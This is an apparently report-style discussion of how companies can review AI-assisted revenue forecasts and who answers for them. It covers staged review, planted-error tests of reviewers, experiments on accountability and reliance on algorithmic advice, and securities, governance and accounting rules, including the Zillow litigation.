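A reviewer should look closely at the growth assumption behind a forecast. *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, by Beetsma, Busse and colleagues, examined EU governments' year-ahead budget forecasts from the start of monetary union until the pandemic. It found that the best predictor of an over-optimistic budget was an over-optimistic forecast of economic growth. The equivalent in a company is the sales growth rate, which may determine the figures for hiring, commissions and warehouse space as well as revenue.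 Checking each line separately would take days and might never reveal that they all depend on one doubtful number.

The same study found that councils appeared to help when they had a high impact in the media. A council usually can't force a finance minister to change a forecast, but it can publicly embarrass the minister. A company's assurer can't turn to the press, so her influence has to come from inside the company, for example from a right to send unresolved objections to the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

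Outside forecasters can be biased too. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012) compared governments' budget forecasts with those of international organisations and found that the governments did no worse, and that the organisations' forecasts also showed political biases. This is consistent with the results on fiscal councils, because an international organisation that makes its own forecast is doing a different job from a council that questions the government's. It suggests that a company shouldn't assume a consultant's forecast is neutral just because it comes from outside.

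National forecasts also differ from company forecasts in ways that could make review more or less useful. A finance ministry employs many economists and publishes its numbers, so a council can compare them with other published forecasts. A company's assurer often has no similar forecasts for comparison, but can ask a colleague about a particular contract. The finding that outside review can help probably applies to companies better than any estimate of how much it helps.

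### Checking inputs before the final number

Consultants who advise finance teams often argue that review should shift from the finished number to the inputs and assumptions. Seufert's advice to watch the drivers is one example. These consultants reason that an AI tool can produce a tidy forecast from bad data in seconds, so a tidy appearance is very little evidence that the forecast is sound. No experiment seems to have compared reviewing inputs and assumptions with reviewing the finished number in a finance team.

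Other evidence supports it indirectly. Misread instructions and poor judgement caused most of the inaccurate spreadsheets in the test by Poeltl and colleagues, and a reviewer can seldom detect either from the final number alone. The European results on economic growth also suggest that one early assumption can distort a whole budget.

But early review isn't enough by itself. Officials made the West Coast mistake when they used the model's output, so even a perfect check of the input data would not have caught it. People also tend to adjust forecasts near the end, when a deadline is close and a manager may want a higher number. The review process below therefore runs from the request until the actual result is known. It combines the American and British systems, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

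| Stage | Who | What they check | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | CFO | Whether she wants a forecast or a target | The decision it will inform and the error she can accept |
| Data | Analyst, then assurer | Totals against the accounts, one-off items, new sources | Sources and dates |
| Baseline | Analyst | Past errors, changes since last quarter | Tool version, instructions and every run |
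| Adjustment | Analyst | Whether the baseline already allows for the event | First estimate, size of change, reason and evidence |
| Review | Assurer | The largest assumptions, and the spreadsheet against the request | Errors found and how the analyst responded |
| Approval | CFO | Objections that remain | Final number and the reason for any late change |
| Result | Assurer | Each version of the forecast against the actual figure | Error at each stage |

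Suppose the company had reviewed its first-quarter forecast this way. The assurer would have seen $6 million for a promised order and asked how often such orders had arrived on time. Three of the last five had arrived in the expected quarter, so she would have suggested counting 60% of the value, or $3.6 million. That would have lowered the forecast from $104 million to $101.6 million, closer to the actual revenue of $100 million. Five orders are too few to give a reliable rate, and the customer would either place the order or not, but the CFO would have known how much of the forecast depended on it.

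Most quarters should need only this ordinary review. A company could require a deeper one when any of the following happens:

- The forecast is close to a level that would change a decision, such as the minimum revenue that a lender requires.
- The team has changed the tool, its instructions or a major source of data.
- Someone wants to use the forecast for a purpose that the team did not design it for.
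- The latest error was well outside the usual range.
- The analyst's first estimate is unusually far from the baseline.

The company can set the last of these limits from its own records. In the invented year described earlier, the baseline's typical miss was about $4.5 million (the square root of the average squared error). If earlier years were similar, a gap of twice that, or $9 million, would be a sensible trigger for a deeper review. The analyst's first estimate was $10 million above the baseline, so it would have triggered one. The review might involve a call to the customer or an estimate from a second analyst who has seen neither number.

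An agent also needs written limits. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is and isn't for, who can start it, which data and systems it can use, and what actions it can take. It may also specify when a person must review the agent's work or suspend the agent.

For a quarterly forecast, an agent could read the accounts, run models and propose changes without asking. It should not be able to do any of the following alone:

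- Change the accounts or overwrite the baseline.
- Enter a figure in the approved budget.
- Edit its own checks, permissions or log.
- Delete runs that it has discarded.
- Send the forecast to anyone outside the team, or to software that acts on it.

The company should enforce these limits through the agent's access rights, because withholding permission to edit a file protects it better than a written instruction not to edit it.

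The OCC framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster notes that the choice between them may depend on how serious, reversible and numerous the actions are. If an agent proposes 400 small adjustments a month, a person who must approve each one will probably stop reading them. It would be better for her to approve the large ones individually and check a random sample of the rest.

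### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of errors. If a second reviewer also misses 30%, and the two miss errors independently, they will both miss only 9%, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But if they miss exactly the same errors, they will still miss 30% together, and the company has paid for a second review without catching anything more. If each reviewer misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

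Both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

Reviewers will tend to miss the same errors if some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose a fifth of the errors come from an assumption hidden in a formula, which nobody notices by reading the finished forecast. Each reviewer misses all of those and 12.5% of the rest, or 30% overall. Two such reviewers together miss about 21%, and ten would still miss about 20%. One person who rebuilt the formula from the original contract terms might find the hidden error in an hour.

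Reviewers may also take less care when they know that someone else is checking. If each of them missed 55% of errors instead of 30%, two independent reviewers would together miss about 30%, the same as one careful reviewer. Nobody has measured how often this happens in finance teams, but when six people sign a forecast, each has an obvious reason to assume that the other five looked closely.

Giving reviewers different jobs is therefore better than asking them all whether the forecast looks right. One could trace the largest figures back to contracts and accounts without reading the AI's commentary. Another could make a rough forecast before seeing the finished one. Each reviewer should write down their findings separately before the group compares them.

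The same problem affects models. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, because one fault could affect several of them. An AI reviewer may repeat the mistakes of the AI that drafted the forecast, particularly if both use the same model.

### Planting known errors to measure detection

A company can test how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some in a copy of the forecast. Someone outside the review changes a few figures, keeps a private list of the changes and counts how many the reviewers find. Laboratory researchers do much the same when they give people deliberately wrong AI answers, and airport security uses software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

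There is little sign of this in forecasting. The closest example in the AQuA Book comes from Britain's energy department, which runs training sessions where people from across government look for faults planted in a model. The Government Analysis Function presents the sessions as an introduction to the department's system for checking models, and gives no detection rates.

Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors, along with 4 real errors that nobody had planted. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found 80% of the real errors:

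Estimated real errors = 4 / 0.8 = 5

So about one real error probably remains. But with only ten planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. At 44%, there would be about nine real errors, and five would still be in the forecast. Finding 32 of 40 planted errors over several quarters would narrow the range to 64–91%.

The test can also show whether a second reviewer is worth having. Suppose a company plants 20 errors, and two people working separately each miss 6. If they miss errors independently, they should both miss only about two. If they both miss five, the pair has missed 25% of the errors, compared with 30% for one person. An overlap that large would happen by chance only about once in 450 tests, so the company should change what the second person checks.

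The result depends on which errors the company plants. A missing minus sign is easy to find, so a test full of such errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. The company should copy mistakes that AI tools and people make, such as treating a one-off contract as lasting growth. It should plant some of them in the source data, because errors in the finished spreadsheet won't show whether anyone checks the inputs.

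The company should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who marks every line as suspicious will find all the planted errors without showing which figures are wrong. If she finds 8 of 10 planted errors but also questions 40 correct figures, her colleagues will spend their time defending them and may start to ignore her.

A planted error could end up in the real budget, so the person who plants errors should work only on a copy, and the approver should never receive that copy. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. They may then look harder than usual, so the measured rate would overstate how many errors they usually catch. That extra care could also be the main benefit of the tests, especially when real errors are rare.

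Companies can test AI reviewers in the same way and at much lower cost. Before relying on a model to check this year's budget, a company can have it check hundreds of copies of last year's, each with a different error. If the model catches nearly every broken formula but few misread instructions, the human reviewer should spend her time comparing the budget with the request.

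## Does being answerable make people forecast better?

Being answerable probably does make people forecast better, at least when they answer for the accuracy of their forecasts and see results often. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people who answered for accuracy did better than people who answered for their method, although the second group wrote more persuasive explanations. But people who expect criticism also try to protect themselves from it, and one way to do that is to leave someone else's number unchanged.

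The evidence comes from forecasts of world events, a case about a fictional company that makes walking aids, and estimates of house and apartment prices. None of it comes from people who were accountable for a real budget.

### Answering for the result or for the method

Outcome accountability means judging forecasters on how accurate their forecasts proved, while process accountability means judging them on how they made the forecasts. The analyst's revenue forecast of $104 million, for example, was $4 million too high. Under pure outcome accountability, her manager would count the miss against her without asking about the promised order behind it. Under pure process accountability, he would ask whether she had checked the promise, and if she had, he wouldn't hold the miss against her.

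In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) set out the arguments for process accountability and for outcome accountability among intelligence analysts, who also have to forecast things they can't control. Supporters of process accountability say it is unfair to blame analysts for events nobody could foresee, and that fear of blame makes them copy the consensus or insist that a bad forecast was only wrong about timing. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that checks on method turn into ritual, and that analysts then put their effort into looking rigorous.

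Earlier experiments had mixed results. In some, accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made them defensive, more committed to failing projects and more easily distracted by unhelpful details.

### The ten-month tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiment to compare the two kinds. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their forecasts at any time. All first took a 90-minute course that covered, among other things, looking up how often similar events had happened.

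The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both equally. Half of the method score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the course.

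Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives the correct one a probability of p scores:

Brier score = (1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)²

The table shows the score of each group's averaged forecasts. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

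| Group answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and method | 0.297 | 61% |
| Method | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The bottom row is the least reliable. Chang and colleagues warn that they did not randomly assign people to the group that was not held accountable, which used a separate website and received no training or feedback. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the group's poor score, because an untrained group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.269. Lack of feedback might, since it is hard to improve without learning how earlier forecasts turned out.

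The differences among the other three groups are more trustworthy, but small for individuals. A typical person in the method group scored 0.018 worse than one in the accuracy group. That difference was barely statistically significant, and a second measure of error showed no significant difference. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the accuracy group was more accurate on later ones, which suggests that its members learned more from their results.

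The method group's worse result is surprising, because in all three groups the people who reported using the course's advice more were also more accurate. Perhaps rewarding a habit changes it. Good forecasters update often because they keep finding new information, but people who earn points for updating may do it when they have learned nothing new. A finance team would run the same risk if it scored analysts on how many documents they attached to a forecast.

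The method group was better at sharing its knowledge. Outside forecasters who read its written reasons changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the group that answered for both and 8.2% for the accuracy group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was similar whichever group wrote the reasons. That is about 90 improved forecasts per 1,000 readings of the method group's reasons, compared with 70 for the accuracy group's.

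For a finance team, making forecasters answerable for both accuracy and method looks like the best choice. Individuals in that group were about as accurate as those in the accuracy group, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the method group's. An approver needs a good explanation as well as a good forecast, because she has to decide whether to believe the forecast.

The accuracy result may not carry over as well to quarterly revenue forecasting. Tournament forecasters received new scores about three times a month, while a quarterly forecast produces only four results a year, too few to tell skill from luck. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold when people get less feedback.

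### When forecasters can change the result

A sales director can affect the sales he forecasts, whereas nobody in the tournament could make North Korea test a missile. Suppose he has forecast $104 million for the quarter and revenue is heading for $100 million. If he ships $4 million of April's orders in March, his forecast will look perfect, but the next quarter will start $4 million short.

According to research that Tetlock and Mellers cite, division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, both of which cost the company money. The bonuses rewarded earnings growth, not accurate forecasts, but a bonus for accuracy would also give managers a reason to move sales between quarters.

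A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If finance forecasts a shortfall and the CFO responds with a promotion that closes the gap, the forecast will look too low. Tetlock and Mellers call this a self-negating prophecy. A company can allow for it by recording what the forecast assumed management would do and what anyone did because of the forecast.

People can also improve their scores by choosing to forecast items that are easy to predict. An analyst who forecasts rent will nearly always beat one who forecasts new contracts. Comparing each analyst with the AI baseline for the same line item is fairer than comparing them with each other.

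### Using an adviser as cover

Accountability can make a forecast worse if the forecaster can escape it by relying on someone else's number. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2024), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who all had budget responsibility and supervised staff in their real jobs. In the experiment, they ran a business unit that made walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales.

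Each manager received a forecast from an adviser, described as either a marketing expert or an AI, and could change it. The forecast was the same in both cases and deliberately poor: a weighted average of the previous year's sales and forecast, which lags behind when sales are growing.

If the final forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers would not have to write one if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

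| Adviser | Way out? | Managers | Average adjustment | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 43 | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| Human expert | Yes | 23 | 2.8% | 18.4% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.2% | 17.0% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 6.0% | 17.0% |

When the adviser was a human expert, managers who had a way out changed the poor forecast about half as much as those without one, and their final error was larger. When the adviser was an AI, having a way out made no clear difference. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expect their bosses to blame a person more readily than software, so an AI gives them less protection. But managers who had a way out felt less responsible for the forecast with both kinds of adviser, which doesn't fit that explanation very well.

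The results are only suggestive. The difference between the human expert and the AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), as did the increase in error with the human expert, even on a more lenient one-sided test (p = 0.09). The researchers also excluded 82 of the original 225 managers for failing questions about the instructions. The groups with a way out ended up smaller, perhaps because their instructions were harder to follow, so the remaining managers may not have been fully comparable. The way out also spared managers only 200 characters of writing, which is a much weaker temptation than saving a career.

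Managers who found the AI socially competent, meaning comfortable to deal with, seemed more willing to use it to avoid responsibility. Among managers who had a way to do so, this group changed the AI's forecast by an average of 4.5%, compared with 6.9% for the others, and had a final error of 18.9%, compared with 15.9%. Judging from these averages, the first group had only about 12 managers and the second about 21. The researchers also asked about social competence after the managers had made their forecasts, so some may have felt more comfortable with the AI because they had just followed it.

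The AI in this experiment was only a written description. A current assistant can talk, explain its forecast and respond politely to criticism, so managers may find it more socially competent and use it more to deflect blame. But people who use a chatbot every day have seen it make mistakes, and may doubt that a board would accept its advice as an excuse. An experiment could test this by giving managers the same poor forecast from a talking assistant and from a plain spreadsheet.

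Taking advice may also protect people from blame less than they hope. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three representative American samples, testing whether an algorithm's advice changed how people blamed a judge. They found no support for the shifts in blame they had expected, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. A company's board may react differently from the public, but a manager who copies an AI's number to avoid blame could be giving up accuracy without gaining any protection.

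### Figures that outsiders will check

People may rely on an algorithm more when they have to defend a figure to an outsider. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Half were deciding whether to sell it, and the other half had to report its value on a loan application, which a lender would check.

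After making a first estimate, each participant received advice from either an estate agent or an algorithm. The advice was always 6% below their first estimate. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price. The table gives the average weight on advice, where 1 means adopting the adviser's number.

| Purpose | Adviser | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
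|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | Algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application | Algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application | Estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When people knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave it much more weight for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this result, so they explored it in a second experiment with 101 people. When told to produce an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm as their adviser, but when asked for an accurate one, 63% chose the estate agent. Part of the reason people like an algorithm for a figure that others will check seems to be that the algorithm looks unbiased.

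That should worry an approver who has to present a budget to lenders or a board. An AI forecast can feel easy to defend simply because no colleague with a bonus at stake produced it, even if nobody has checked its past errors. In the loan task, telling people about the algorithm's accuracy did not change how much they relied on it, although it considerably raised their reliance on the estate agent. The researchers suggest that people who expect scrutiny notice the 10% of cases the algorithm gets wrong. Reliance on the algorithm may also have been so high already that it had little room to rise.

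The experiment measured how much people relied on the advice but not whether they were right to. The workers earned a dollar each and had no real lender to face. Their concern about justifying their use of the advice averaged 3.8 on a seven-point scale for the loan and 3.4 for the sale, so the two situations felt only slightly different. The paper dates from November 2023, and there was no sign of a published version by early December 2026.

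It also matters whether people know what their audience wants to hear. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite an auditing experiment in which subordinates who knew their supervisor's view tended to supply evidence that matched it. A CFO who says at the start of the quarter that she hopes for $110 million may therefore get an analysis that supports that figure, and she would learn more if she asked for the forecast before sharing her hopes.

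These studies give little reason to think that accountability alone stops people from accepting a machine's mistakes. In the walking-aid experiment, managers who had to answer for a poor AI forecast corrected it no better than those who could avoid answering for it. In the house experiment, people who expected scrutiny relied more on an untested algorithm. But neither study gave people an easy way to check the advice, so they had few options besides trusting it or guessing.

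### Paying people for accuracy

A bonus is a simple form of outcome accountability, and it can make people rely more on a good algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices, most of them with an algorithm's advice. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed for prizes. Both incentives made people spend longer on the task and give the advice more weight. *Management Science* published the study in January 2026.

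Participants guessed the nightly price of apartments in Vienna with advice from an algorithm that was much better at the task than they were. Paying them for accuracy raised the weight they gave its advice by roughly 0.1. However, the incentives didn't consistently make their final estimates more accurate, because their first guesses and their use of the advice varied so much. If a finance team's analysts move closer to the AI's forecasts after the team introduces an accuracy bonus, that doesn't necessarily mean their forecasts have improved.

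Older experiments found the opposite effect on reliance. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier research summary, describes studies from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives seemed to make people work harder on their own answers instead of using a helpful algorithm. People may have become more used to taking a computer's advice since then, but differences between the tasks could also explain the change.

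Incentives seem most useful when people can tell good advice from bad. A bonus made people in Vienna follow a helpful algorithm more, and it made people in the "I don't know" experiments follow a usually wrong AI less. But it had no consistent effect on Beck and colleagues' reviewers, so money can't replace giving people the time and data to check.

Greiner and colleagues also found that people relied more on the algorithm when it was described as including human expertise, especially if their pay was fixed. A software seller's claim that experts helped build a forecasting tool could likewise lead a finance team to rely on it more, even if the experts didn't improve it.

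### What written reasons deter

Many companies ask anyone who changes a forecast to write down why. This reduces the number and size of changes, according to research by Fildes and Goodwin that Aschauer and colleagues cite. Since many small changes to demand forecasts make them worse, fewer changes should often help. But the rule works by making changes take more effort, and a useful change can take as much effort to explain as a useless one.

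Suppose a team would normally make 20 changes a month. Eight of them each remove $200,000 of forecast error, and the other 12 each add $50,000.

Error removed = 8 × $200,000 − 12 × $50,000 = $1 million

If the rule stops nine useless changes and two useful ones, the remaining changes remove $1.05 million, so the team is slightly better off. If it stops nine useless changes and four useful ones, the remaining changes remove only $650,000. In this example, stopping one useful change cancels out the benefit of stopping four useless ones.

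The rule may also stop the wrong changes. An account manager who senses from a few phone calls that a customer is unhappy may find that hard to justify in writing and leave the forecast alone. A colleague who notices a random rise in last month's sales can easily think up a reason for it. The change that is easier to explain would then be made over the one that is more likely to be right. Adding a box to the form for weak evidence, with a rough probability and a date for checking it, would let the account manager record the concern honestly.

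Asking for reasons only when someone changes the AI's number also makes accepting it the easy choice. The managers in the walking-aid experiment had a similarly easy option. For the few lines that matter most, a company could ask for a one-sentence reason whether or not the number changes, such as "Left at $98 million because the promised order has no contract." Nobody seems to have tested this, but people would no longer avoid giving a reason by accepting the AI's number.

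AI assistants may also weaken the rule. Writing 200 characters used to take a little thought, but an assistant can now produce a plausible paragraph in seconds. If analysts let it write their reasons, the rule will deter fewer useless changes and reviewers will learn less from the reasons. A requirement to give a checkable fact, such as a contract number or the name of the customer who called, would be harder to satisfy with fluent writing alone.

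### Separating blame, monitoring and the right to object

A company that holds an employee accountable for her use of AI might blame her for its errors, keep a record of how she used its output, or let her challenge it. Each could have a different effect on how much she relies on the AI. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* describes research at a large German bank, where loan officers had to answer for an AI system's lending decisions but could not override them. The researchers, who followed the bank from 2019 to 2025, found that employees in this position reinterpret, reshape and sometimes hide AI decisions to protect their credibility.

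An approver who has to accept a centrally produced forecast could react in the same way, for instance by presenting the AI's number as her own judgement. Reviewers would then not know which parts of the forecast a person had considered.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) are trying to separate these effects in a trial in progress, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. They plan two experiments, each with about 400 online participants who predict product demand from two pieces of numerical information. In the first, some participants learn that they are responsible for the AI's errors, while others learn that an outside analytics team monitors and corrects the AI. The researchers also vary what they tell participants about how the AI was built and how reliable it is, and one group gets no AI.

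The second experiment splits accountability into liability (who takes the blame), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output). The main measure in both experiments is how much weight people give the AI's advice, and the researchers will also record forecast error. If monitoring improves people's use of the AI and blame doesn't, a company could log every forecast without threatening to blame anyone for a bad quarter.

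The trial runs until December 2027, and there was no sign of results by early December 2026. Dharanikota and Ilango registered it on 30 March 2026, after its listed start date of October 2025, so the registration is weaker protection against changing the plan after seeing data. With only about 80 people in each group, it could also miss effects that matter. If people's average weights on advice have a standard deviation of 0.3, the smallest difference that a comparison of two such groups would detect 80% of the time is:

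2.8 × 0.3 × √(2/80) ≈ 0.13

That is larger than the increase of roughly 0.1 from paying for accuracy in Vienna. So even if the trial finds no effect, the right to object could still change people's reliance on AI about as much as a bonus does.

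## Who is responsible for an AI-assisted forecast under company rules and law?

People are responsible for an AI-assisted forecast, because software has no legal duties. Which people are responsible depends on how the company uses the forecast. If the forecast stays inside the company, responsibility depends mainly on company rules and directors' general duties. If the company publishes it or uses it to value something in its accounts, securities law, governance codes and auditing standards also apply.

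Most of these rules are older than today's AI tools, and courts have rarely applied them to AI-generated projections. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. The closest case on published forecasts is the Zillow investors' lawsuit, which the company agreed to settle in October 2026.

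### Assigning responsibility for an internal budget

About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered in Delaware, so its law on directors' duties matters most in the United States. *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026) explains that directors have a duty of care, which includes informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts presume that directors acted in the company's interest and seldom second-guess their business decisions.

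Directors are unlikely to be liable just because a $104 million revenue forecast proved $4 million too high. A court would ask how they had informed themselves, which is closer to process accountability than to outcome accountability. The legal standard can be low. Mojica imagines an AI system that catches only 40% of illegal payments, and argues that the board might escape liability because it had at least set up a system. A company that wants accurate budgets needs stricter rules than the law sets.

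Those rules have to name people. "Finance reviewed the forecast" leaves nobody to ask about the promised $6 million order. A usable assignment for the first-quarter forecast might look like this:

| Owner of | Person | Answers for | Can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Financial controller | Whether past revenue and open orders match the accounts | Data from an unchecked source |
| Promised order | Sales director | Its likely size and date, with evidence | A change to the assumption that nobody discussed with him |
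| Model | Head of planning | The tool's version, settings and past errors | Use of the tool for an untested purpose |
| Final number | CFO | The $104 million and the decision to use it | The whole forecast |

Each important assumption needs its own owner, because the person who knows about the order may know nothing about exchange rates. The sales director also has a bonus at stake, so the independent review described earlier is still needed. If the company uses a chatbot from an outside supplier, someone inside the company still has to own the model, since the supplier won't know what it is being used for.

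If an agent updates the forecast every night, the CFO can't inspect all 90 forecasts it produces each quarter. She is instead responsible for the limits she sets for the agent and for how she handles exceptions.

### Can directors rely on software as an expert?

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on information from officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts. An expert must be a "person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, and the directors must reasonably believe the matter is within that person's competence.

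Mojica argues that AI fits none of these categories, and that every case so far has involved information from humans. Legal commentary on Mondaq similarly concludes that a board has to rely on the people who use and validate the AI, rather than on the AI itself. If the CFO presents the $104 million forecast, directors can rely on her. If a director asks a chatbot for a forecast during the meeting, the protection probably doesn't cover directors who rely on its answer.

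It is unsettled whether directors are protected when they rely on an expert who relied on AI, a question Mojica raises. It is also unsettled whether a forecast saved in a company's planning system counts as one of its "records". A company might argue that it does, but that would make the requirement for a competent person easy to avoid. Until a court decides, it is safer for the CFO to tell the board what the AI did, who checked it and what they found. Directors who hear that nobody checked the forecast will find it harder to show that they relied on it in good faith.

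### When the company publishes the forecast

A public company often gives investors a revenue forecast. American law encourages this with a "safe harbor", a rule that shields companies from some lawsuits when a forecast proves wrong. Under the US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5*, it covers projections of revenue and earnings, along with the assumptions behind them. Either of two main defences is enough:

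- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ.
- The investors can't prove that the executive officer who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, can still act. It doesn't cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering or a takeover offer for shares, or those included in financial statements prepared under American accounting rules. The law doesn't itself require a company to update a forecast.

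The text does not distinguish AI forecasts from any others. The second defence depends on what the approving officer knew, which gives officers a reason not to ask questions. A CFO who never asks how firm the promised order is may be better protected than one who asks and learns that the customer has cancelled.

The Zillow case shows the limits of the protection. Investors alleged that managers had raised the algorithm's offers for homes by as much as 7%, according to the order in which the US District Court for the Western District of Washington let them sue as a group (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, 2024). Zillow's home purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, and the company told investors that better pricing models and strong consumer demand explained the increase.

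In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), Zillow argued that the safe harbor protected its statements. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington accepted this for only one exchange, in which an executive said that some cost improvements were "durable" and would bring future savings. Other statements included claims about the present or the past, and adding "we expect" to such a claim didn't turn all of it into a forecast. The court also found it plausible that Zillow's standard warnings were inadequate because the risks had already occurred. By the same reasoning, a company that knows an order has slipped can't safely rely on a warning that orders "may" slip.

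In September 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision to let investors sue Zillow as a group (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, 2025). The court contrasted Zillow's claims of progress on its pricing models with its later admission that it had been "unable to accurately forecast future home prices". The ruling does not set a precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Just over three weeks later, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement still needs court approval, and it means no trial will establish whether the allegations were true.

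The investors complained more about how the company had described its forecasting than about a bad forecast. A company that credits its AI for a number that managers raised by hand could face the same complaint. The approver should therefore check the description as well as the figure, and a log of adjustments lets her do that. In a lawsuit, the log would also be evidence that could help either side.

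A false statement about a company's AI can remove legal protection from the forecast attached to it. Suppose a company announces, "Our AI has halved our forecast error, so we expect revenue of $104 million." In *Operational AI washing*, the law firm Akerman argues that, under a 2017 Ninth Circuit decision, a false claim about the present, such as the halved error, can remove the projection's safe harbor. *2025's defining AI securities litigation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, also describes courts applying familiar securities law to companies' statements about AI.

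### What officers and boards sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and CFO of an American public company to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important false statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Under the act's criminal provision, an officer who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the violation was wilful.

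The certification covers any figure in the accounts that depends on an internal budget, but not the budget itself. This applies whether a person or an AI drafted the forecast. The officers also certify that they are responsible for controls that bring important information to their attention. This partly offsets the incentive not to ask questions, because a CFO who has arranged never to hear bad news about a large order would struggle to defend those controls.

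Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the board must say in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance-sheet date, and describe any that were not. This new requirement, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) quotes in *Provision 29 Mythbuster* (2026), applies to financial periods that began on or after 1 January 2026. For a company whose year ends in December, the first balance-sheet date covered is 31 December 2026. *Provision 29 Mythbuster* says that reporting begins in 2027.

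Each board decides which of its controls are material. According to RSM UK's *Internal controls requirements of the UK Corporate Governance Code*, the FRC's examples include controls over price-sensitive reporting and new technologies such as AI. A board could reasonably include the review of an AI-assisted profit forecast it plans to publish, but probably not the review of one department's travel budget.

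The declaration gives investors limited assurance. Companies can depart from a provision if they explain why, according to the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance*. Auditors have to read the declaration and consider whether it conflicts with what they learned during the audit, but they don't have to test the controls behind it, and their opinion on the accounts doesn't cover it. Investors who read that a company's forecasting controls are effective are therefore relying mainly on the board's assessment.

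### How forecasts enter the accounts

Some of the figures in a company's accounts depend on forecasts. Under the international accounting standard IAS 36, a company can't carry an asset in its accounts at more than it could recover by using or selling it. To estimate the value from using it, management starts with approved budgets or forecasts, normally covering up to five years, and discounts the expected cash flows to their present value.

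Suppose a company values a division at $46 million in its accounts, and an AI-assisted budget shows it producing $12 million in cash at the end of each of the next five years, after which it will close. At a discount rate of 8%, the division is worth:

Value = $12 million × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) / 0.08 ≈ $47.9 million

That is more than $46 million, so the company records no loss. If the forecast were 10% lower, the value would fall to $43.1 million. Unless the company could sell the division for more, it would have to record a loss of about $2.9 million. Someone who approved the budget only for planning may not realise that it also supports this figure.

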